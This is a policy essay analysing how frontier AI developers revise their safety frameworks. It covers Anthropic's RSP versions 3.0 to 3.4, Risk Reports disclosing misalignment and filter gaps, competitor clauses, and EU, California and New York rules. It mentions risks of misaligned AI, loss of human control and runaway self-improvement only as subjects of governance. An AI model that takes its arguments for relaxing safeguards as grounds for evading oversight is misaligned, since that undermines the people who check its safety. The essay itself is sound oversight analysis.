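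They became more positive after studying the policy in detail. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the competitor clause in version 2.2 already gave the company an exception. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the last option, and they valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, particularly the information about models that Anthropic uses only internally.

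This comparison leaves out some alternatives. Anthropic could have kept a pause commitment for the next threshold only, or let an outside body decide whether an exception applied. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would have placed little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

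They also had two lasting concerns. One was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The other was that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks might cite version 3.0 as a reason to weaken theirs without adding comparable transparency. They concluded that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

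### What changed between April and July

Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every change marked, for each version from 3.1 to 3.4. It provides none for version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Defines the automated research threshold more precisely; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it; no longer specifies "separate" internal reviewers for Risk Reports | Mostly clarification, with looser internal review |
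| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust | Stricter |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changes when a single model needs an extra risk analysis between reports | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Raises the automated research threshold; reduces the number of staff who must see unredacted reports; allows reports to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mostly looser |

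Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the automated research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant progress itself or researchers' productivity. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant progress. If the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling. A company would also reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

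Version 3.4 made the doubling test harder to meet. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some scale before AI contributed much to research. Other sources of progress have since weakened, so the gain would now be only 6 points without AI, but with AI it is 12. That meets the test in version 3.1, because 12 is twice 6. Version 3.4 also requires twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, which is 20 points in this example, so a gain of 12 no longer qualifies. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady or slowing progress would not qualify. This reason is coherent, and readers can judge it, but the change still lets AI do more of the research before the threshold's safeguards apply.

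Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold easier to cross in one way and harder in another. Previously, a model had to offer significant help with weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Now the damage only has to be comparable to the pandemic, but the model has to be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists (perhaps hundreds of people). A model that offers significant help but can't replace such a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The only reason Anthropic gives in its changelog is that the revision better tracks "the threat model of concern".

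Version 3.3 makes a less conspicuous change to the baseline for judging new models. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to produce an extra analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report. It now compares the new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in a system card. A series of modest improvements, each with its own system card, might therefore never trigger an extra analysis, even if the last model is far more capable than any in the report. This gap can grow for only a few months before the next regular Risk Report.

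The quality of the published reasons varies too. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive. It gave no reason for removing the word "separate" from the rule on internal reviewers in version 3.1. The summary of that version on the policy's web page omits the change, although the changelog in the policy mentions it in general terms.

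### What the August Risk Report disclosed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering February to 15 July. It rates risk by type of threat across Anthropic's models, not for each release. The appendices to the first report, from February, list all Claude models by release date and describe the ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels. Rating risk by type of threat is good for showing the total risk from a company's models, but it cannot show whether a particular new model lost some protection, so readers still need the system cards for that.

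*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page report, lists the changes in Anthropic's risk ratings. The rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because models now scored too high on its best tests. Anthropic also retroactively worsened its assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters.

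The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, over eleven months, Anthropic did not run its biological weapons filters on 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. Such filters are part of the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic promises to maintain whatever competitors do. At the company's usual pace, eleven months spans several model releases. Neither the written promise nor the system cards published in that time led to the problem's discovery, and the February report's risk rating did not account for it.

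Supporters of revisable policies can point out that Anthropic disclosed this embarrassing failure, as its policy requires. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, that he had been wrong to doubt the value of Risk Reports, because the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. Critics can point out that a company's account of its safeguards can't be more accurate than its own knowledge of them, and that regular outside testing of the filters might have found the gap much sooner.

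### A first test of the incentive argument

If burdensome obligations made Anthropic reluctant to declare that it had reached a threshold, lighter ones should make it more willing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made such a declaration on 10 November 2026, when it told investors in a filing that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one.

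The declaration fits the argument, since the old policy could have obliged the company to pause after a similar finding. But Anthropic had other reasons to make it. It was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors can face legal action. METR had also published the results of an 11-week investigation five days before the filing. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The threshold is a doubling, which falls within that interval, so the measurement alone could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

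The declaration may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Removing the pause commitment did not make the threshold easier to judge.

It is also unclear what the declaration requires Anthropic to do about outside review. Review is automatic only for reports on a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its finding on models it had not yet built. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request a review.

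METR's work also shows that a developer's reasons can be published without most of the evidence behind them. METR had access to internal data, interviewed staff and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He may be right, but the same reason will apply to much of the evidence about the most capable models. Outsiders will then have to trust a reviewer who has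 seen it, and Anthropic's policy guarantees them such a reviewer only under narrow conditions or when the Trust requests a review.

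## The case for judging safeguards against what competitors do

Fixed commitments and revisable policies both compare a developer's safeguards with what that developer previously had or promised. A third view compares them with the safeguards on rival models. Its supporters look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other available models already pose. They argue that if a comparable model is available without a certain safeguard, keeping that safeguard burdens users and the developer but prevents little harm.

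### How marginal risk works

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a biological weapon, and a rival has released an equally capable model without a filter. If all of them can use the rival's model, a developer's own filter does not change how many get help, but it blocks some legitimate biologists and costs money to run. If the developer removed the filter, its model might help all 1,000 people, but this would not add to the risk because they can already get the same help from the rival's model.

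Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 cannot use the rival's model, perhaps because they lack the hardware. A filter that stops 99% of requests keeps help from 198 of them, so removing it would give those 198 help they cannot get from the rival. The argument therefore depends on whether the same people can get equally good help elsewhere, which similar benchmark scores do not establish.

The argument also depends on how long the other source will remain available. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, but a rival that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter next month, and the developer that dropped its filter would then be the weak point.

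The Frontier Model Forum has raised the concern that static thresholds penalise careful developers. A static threshold requires the same safeguards at the same level of ability, whatever other models can do. A developer that tests thoroughly and finds that its model has crossed the threshold must pay for filters and turn some customers away. If its rivals do neither, both those customers and attackers can use the rivals' models instead. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) makes the related argument that some safeguards have much less social value if the industry does not apply them broadly.

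By the same reasoning, the developer with the most capable model keeps its full obligations, because nobody else offers comparable help. Those obligations ease as competitors catch up.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer can take competitors into account when it defines which models are dangerous enough to need safeguards, or when it decides which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly keep competitors out of the definitions by using fixed baselines, under which a rival's release cannot move a model back below a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline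 for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons.

Meta's definition leaves more room to consider competitors' models. Its thresholds, which METR quoted in December 2025, depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Under a literal reading, a model that offers the same help as a rival's does not uniquely enable anything, so it might never reach that threshold. Such a model could still need safeguards, because Meta defines its high and moderate thresholds by how much a model helps an attacker.

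### What the clauses allow

Anthropic introduced its first competitor clause in a footnote to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the opening, which covers a rival that has crossed a capability threshold or is "on track to imminently pass" one, so the clause could apply before the rival had released anything. The table compares this clause with the other companies' provisions and with Anthropic's current rules.

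| Policy | Trigger | Conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | The change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's | A public acknowledgement, and information that supports the comparison |
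| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival crosses a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | No separate test; Anthropic reasons that it would add little risk | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and argues for regulation to the US government |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other models | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve, if the comparison plays a major role | A Risk Report compares Anthropic with its competitors and explains how this affected the decision |
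| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards | The company judges the remaining increase in risk acceptable | No specific duty to disclose the comparison |
| Meta, as quoted by METR | Other means already enable the same attack, which the word "uniquely" implies | None in the definition | None in the definition |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. The company's summary in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only a rival's release, but the framework itself also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released. An outsider would find it hard to confirm what safeguards such a system has.

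OpenAI also considers competitors in ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it must consider is the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not apply the special clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without a separate announcement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary. The baseline includes only other companies' models, so OpenAI cannot use a poorly protected model of its own to justify a poorly protected successor.

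Google DeepMind has no separate competitor clause, but it treats rivals' models as one of several factors when it assesses misuse risk, along with the strength of its own safeguards, the scale of the release and the history of similar incidents. To protect model weights from theft, it can accept security that only matches that of other models with similar abilities, whereas OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival it cites. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but this is different from telling the public that it relied on a competitor's weakness. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this reasoning and extends it to a new, lower tier of biological and chemical risk.

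The rules in Anthropic's version 3.4 apply to a broader decision, whether to go ahead with a model at all. If the company relies on marginal risk, it must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Under these rules, the comparison is with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a rival can still fix a weak filter on its own servers. A developer that treats the weak filter as unavoidable has less reason to press its rival to fix it.

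### Duties to match stronger rivals

A competitor clause can also require a developer to do more. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three commitments of this kind, the first two of which apply only to "highly capable" models, those past the automated research threshold:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
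- **All relevant competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every developer that has such a model, or will soon, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** The safeguard reduces one of the main risks significantly more than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. The company must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay a release.

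These commitments leave a gap. If Anthropic has two close competitors with highly capable models and only one of them is careful, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

The gap may soon matter, given Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about the automated research threshold. The first two commitments cover models Anthropic already has or is about to develop, so whether the commitments require a delay could depend largely on what its competitors are doing.

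Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. It takes on the extra duties only when it has clear or strong evidence about competitors. But to make a marginal risk argument, which can justify going ahead despite high risk, it only has to set out what it knows about them. A cautious rule would require more evidence for relying on a competitor's weak safeguards than for matching a competitor's strong ones. The need for approval by the board and the Trust partly makes up for the lower standard of evidence.

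### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers each receive 100 harmful requests. Their safeguards stop 99, 97 and 90 of them, so 1 + 3 + 10 = 14 of the 300 requests get through. If developers are allowed to match the weakest safeguards and all do, 30 get through. That is more than double, even though both developers that lowered their safeguards can truthfully say a rival was already at that level. If each developer instead has to match the strongest safeguards, 3 get through.

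This assumes that attackers spread their requests evenly and do not look for the weakest model. The table shows how much that matters.

| Requests stopped per 100 | Successes if requests are spread evenly | Successes if all 300 go to the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| 99, 97 and 90 | 14 | 30 |
| 90, 90 and 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 91, 91 and 90 | 28 | 30 |
| 97, 97 and 97 | 9 | 9 |
| 99, 99 and 99 | 3 | 3 |

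If every attacker finds the weakest model, the two careful developers' better safeguards prevent no harm, and lowering them to 90 adds none. The marginal risk argument is most convincing in this case. If attackers use whichever model they already have, the same change lets 16 more requests through. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these two, since a determined group would compare several models but an impulsive individual might not.

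The third row applies one of OpenAI's conditions, that a developer must remain more protective than the rival it cites. The two stronger developers could still fall to 91, and 28 requests would get through, only two fewer than if they had matched the weakest. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would protect much more, because a rise from 14 to 28 is meaningful. However, a developer that expects attackers to choose the weakest model would count 30 successes before and after the change, and could conclude that it had met this condition too. Developers should therefore have to provide evidence about how attackers choose models, which none of these clauses explicitly requires.

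The example leaves out other differences. A request that gets past the safeguards of a more capable model may do more harm, and people whose requests fail on one model can try another. A stricter filter also turns away more legitimate users, and the table does not count them. The developers would also have to know one another's figures and measure them the same way. A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards could weaken its own in response to a gap that does not exist.

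### Collective weakening and public notice

Critics object that competitor clauses let a whole industry lower its standards without any company clearly breaking its rules. The companies that cite the background risk also help to create it. Once the strongest developer in the example has dropped to 91, the next company to review its safeguards faces a lower standard. A new entrant that stops only 70 requests in 100 would give all three a reason to go lower still. Anthropic excluded competitors' language models from its original policy because of this danger, and OpenAI requires stronger safeguards than the rival's for the same reason. Two companies cannot each be more protective than the other on the same measure, but both might claim to be if one counts refusals and the other counts identity checks.

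Supporters reply that developers will respond to their competitors anyway, and that a clause allowing this forces them to do so openly. A public acknowledgement prompts questions about the developer's reasons and draws attention to the careless rival. It may also be better than a strict rule that gives a company a reason to understate what its model can do. Duties like those in Anthropic's Appendix A can raise standards as well as lower them.

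The reply is fairly strong for OpenAI's special clause, which requires public acknowledgement. It is weaker for Anthropic's current policy, under which the explanation may not appear until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. It does not apply to Google DeepMind's framework or Meta's definition, because neither requires the company to announce that it relied on a competitor. OpenAI's clause imposes no upward duties, and Anthropic's policy can require a delay only in limited circumstances.

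There seems to be no documented case of a developer invoking one of these clauses to weaken a safeguard. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not done so, since it promised to acknowledge such a change. It is little evidence about Google DeepMind, whose comparisons are part of an internal risk assessment. OpenAI's announcements in 2026 pointed towards stricter safeguards. In August, the company was applying tougher safeguards during training and rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

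OpenAI's clause also sets no date or condition for restoring a safeguard that the company has relaxed. A rival might repair its model within weeks, while OpenAI's lower standard carries over to later releases. If the exception expired with each new model, OpenAI would at least have to justify it again with current evidence about its competitors.

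## The case for a minimum set by law

Fixed commitments, published reasons and comparisons with rivals mostly leave a company in control of the rules it has to follow. Supporters of a legal minimum expect the company to drop those rules once they become expensive. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard responsible scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, frontier developers need investors and computing suppliers to fund training runs that cost billions, and these backers will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety therefore has to behave like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier.

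Nineteen months later, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. This only partly fits the prediction, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and blamed its rivals rather than its investors. If competition is the main pressure, a rule that binds every competitor would relieve it, and no company can relieve it by rewriting its own policy.

Much depends on what existing laws require when a developer replaces a model or changes its policy. As of December 2026, the European Union's rules and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

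### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers these developers a way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but developers that do not sign must still obey the Act. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

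A signatory to the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the model's "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public, acceptable. It writes its own criteria for this, within limits. It must normally define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. It must also assess every model for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A company can drop nuclear weapons or cyberattacks from a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its policy, but a signatory must still assess both.

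A signatory that changes its safety framework must add a changelog explaining how and why. Within five business days of approving the change, it must give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also review the framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example because a safeguard has become much less effective. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it, and lists each known breach and the reason for it.

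The new text must also be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Unlike under a pure disclosure rule, a well-explained change could still breach the Code if it left the framework below that standard. However, the standard depends partly on developers, because the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what developers themselves accept. If they all lowered their standards together, a regulator would have to rely on research to show that better protection was possible.

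### New models and new versions

The Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. A developer has to write a new Model Report when it pretrains a new base model, but may only have to update the old report when it trains an existing model further.

The company must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office agrees that the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim version. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and state what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must also describe the safeguards and how the model differs from the company's other models.

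The developer must update the report if something materially undermines that justification. The European Commission lists further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer among the changes that can do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

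Unlike the companies' own definitions of a minor release, these rules can cover a version that is no more capable than the last one but refuses less. A material change in a model's "propensities", or behavioral tendencies, is also a possible ground for an update. The rule works only if the developer measures refusals again and notices the change.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A full assessment of every small model would be wasteful, so the Code allows a lighter one if the developer shows, separately for each type of risk, that the new model is no more dangerous than an older one.

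The older model, the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

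The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, including a difference in safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

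The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

Suppose a developer gave model A a full assessment in March and wants to release model B, a smaller model with its own pretraining run, in September. A qualifies as the reference model, and the developer can think of no new way for B to cause harm. B scores 52 on a biology benchmark, against 60 for A, and is also weaker on the tests for manipulation and loss of control. But B scores 47 on the cyber benchmark, against 40 for A, because B trained on more computer code. The developer cannot call that gain minor, so B needs the full assessment for cyber risk.

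Model A refuses 95% of harmful biology requests and model B refuses 88%. Both have a filter that blocks nine in ten of the answers that slip through, so out of 1,000 harmful requests, 5 answers from A and 12 from B reach the user. B knows less biology, so each of its answers may be less useful to an attacker, but the developer has no evidence that this makes up for the larger number. The developer repeats the refusal training until B also refuses 95%, and B then qualifies for the lighter route on biology.

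The developer benefits considerably. It does not have to use independent outside evaluators for the risks on which B qualifies, or give outsiders free access to B to monitor those risks after release. It also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report for a model that qualifies. It still has to send the AI Office a report explaining why the model qualifies.

If A later loses its status as a reference model, perhaps because researchers find a serious weakness in its safeguards, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of B's assessment that it skipped. B can stay on the market during that time only if its own risks remain acceptable.

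The route also seems to prevent gradual drift from each release becoming the baseline for the next. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. B skipped parts of it for biology, so on the most natural reading, the developer cannot use B as the biology reference for model C and would have to compare C with A again.

This is the closest the Code comes to a non-regression rule, but it only decides how much testing a model needs. A developer whose new model is less safe than the last can still release it after a full assessment if the risks meet the developer's own criteria. The publication exemption also limits outside scrutiny. Cheap, widely used models are the most likely to qualify, and the public may never see the comparison that justified the lighter treatment.

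### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

With these powers, officials, unlike the public, can compare the unredacted old and new versions of a framework, ask why a promised safeguard has disappeared, and test the model. They need enough skilled people to do so. In their July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They described the Office's employees as exceptional but too few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

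### California's SB 53

California relies mainly on publication. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets its strictest duties for "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

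Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and nobody has to approve it. The law also does not expressly require the company to publish a change before acting on it, so the public may learn of a weaker safeguard up to 30 days after the company adopts it.

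The company must publish a report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and a system card can serve as the report. It does not have to compare the model with its predecessor, so a company could describe every current safeguard accurately without mentioning that it had dropped one used in the previous model.

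The company also describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model is substantially modified. A Google release shows how much this can matter. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons at greater length. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been using the new model.

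A model can also score higher because it has more time to reason, so the higher score does not prove this. But the case shows why the definition should not depend on what a company calls its model. The EU Code largely avoids the problem by naming extra computing power as a possible reason for an update, even if the weights have not changed.

A company can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation, which matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company is following its framework.

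Unclear wording is a further obstacle. In February 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability but did not clearly apply the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework appeared to require for such models. The company called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

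### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments brought the act close to California's law.

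In New York, large developers will have to follow their published frameworks, review them every year and, according to Davis Polk, justify material changes. Digital Policy Alert reports the same 30-day limit as in California and says large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the framework must, as in California, explain how the company decides that a model is substantially modified. New York therefore mainly adds a second enforcer for similar requirements.

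| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company changes its framework | Changelog with reasons; AI Office receives the full text within five business days | New text and justification published within 30 days | Much the same as California |
| The company releases a new or changed model | Report to the AI Office; full assessment before a deliberate change that undermines the old one | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release |
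| Limit on weakening the framework | Must stay state of the art and keep risks acceptable | None, if the company publishes a justification | None, if the company publishes a justification |
| Enforcement | Information requests, access to models, recalls | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil enforcement against large developers |
| Status in December 2026 | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

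The audits under Illinois SB 315 could do some of the checking that the other two states leave to the company. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, an earlier version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature left this requirement out of the final law.

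Those audits would have tested whether a company complied with its own protocols. An auditor would have caught a company's failure to run a filter it had promised, but would have had no objection if the company had first removed the promise. A federal proposal, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, would go further by having licensed outside organisations assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. An auditor could then object to a company weakening its promises.

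### A binding document that the company can rewrite

The main gap in the state laws is that a company can drop a protection without penalty if it first removes it from its framework and explains why. In March, the company in the earlier example deletes its promise of a second filter for models that can design new pathogens. In April, it publishes the new framework and explains that the second filter blocked too many legitimate researchers. In May, it releases such a model with one filter. The company has not broken SB 53, because it followed its framework and met every deadline. It would have faced a penalty if it had released the same model with the same single filter but left the promise in place.

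The law still makes the company rewrite the rule openly instead of quietly ignoring it. But the penalty for ignoring it is small. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million in less than half an hour.

The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, according to Gallagher. The state can enforce this much thinner document, while Anthropic follows the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily.

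The penalty clause explains why a company would want two documents. If the Responsible Scaling Policy were Anthropic's legal framework, a missed deadline or an overambitious promise could become a violation. Its lawyers would have good reason to remove any promise the company was not certain to keep, and the public might end up with a weaker policy. Keeping the documents separate lets Anthropic set ambitious goals and revise them quickly, but it also means that the state cannot penalise the company simply for breaking promises in its better-known policy. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise legal commitments, and warns that other companies will follow if the one with the strongest reputation for safety does this.

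SB 53 does cover a company's voluntary policy in one respect, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, even outside the framework the law requires. A company that knowingly claimed to run a filter it had switched off could face a penalty. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake about a safeguard would probably go unpunished.

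### Competitors under the law

Laws also have to settle whether a developer can justify weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's. The Code accepts this argument for security against theft. A developer does not have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter. It excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that includes chatbots. This rules out the kind of reasoning that the competitor clauses allow, because a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions but not to a competitor's chatbot.

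### Would disclosure be enough?

Defenders of the California approach argue that a duty to explain changes deters companies from making bad ones. Journalists, customers and the company's own staff can read the justification, and an executive may abandon a change that would look bad once published. This effect is hard to measure because nobody outside the company sees the changes it abandons. The one prominent example is discouraging, since Anthropic had to publicly defend ending its pause commitment and ended it anyway. Publicity probably works better against changes a company would be embarrassed to defend than against those it believes are right.

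A more serious objection to detailed legal standards is that they would soon be out of date. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescribed methods as arguably a strength. Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Anthropic's experience supports him, since the company dropped several of its own 2023 technical rules within two years.

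The thresholds in the laws have the same problem. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covered only a handful of models when the AI Act passed, but the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

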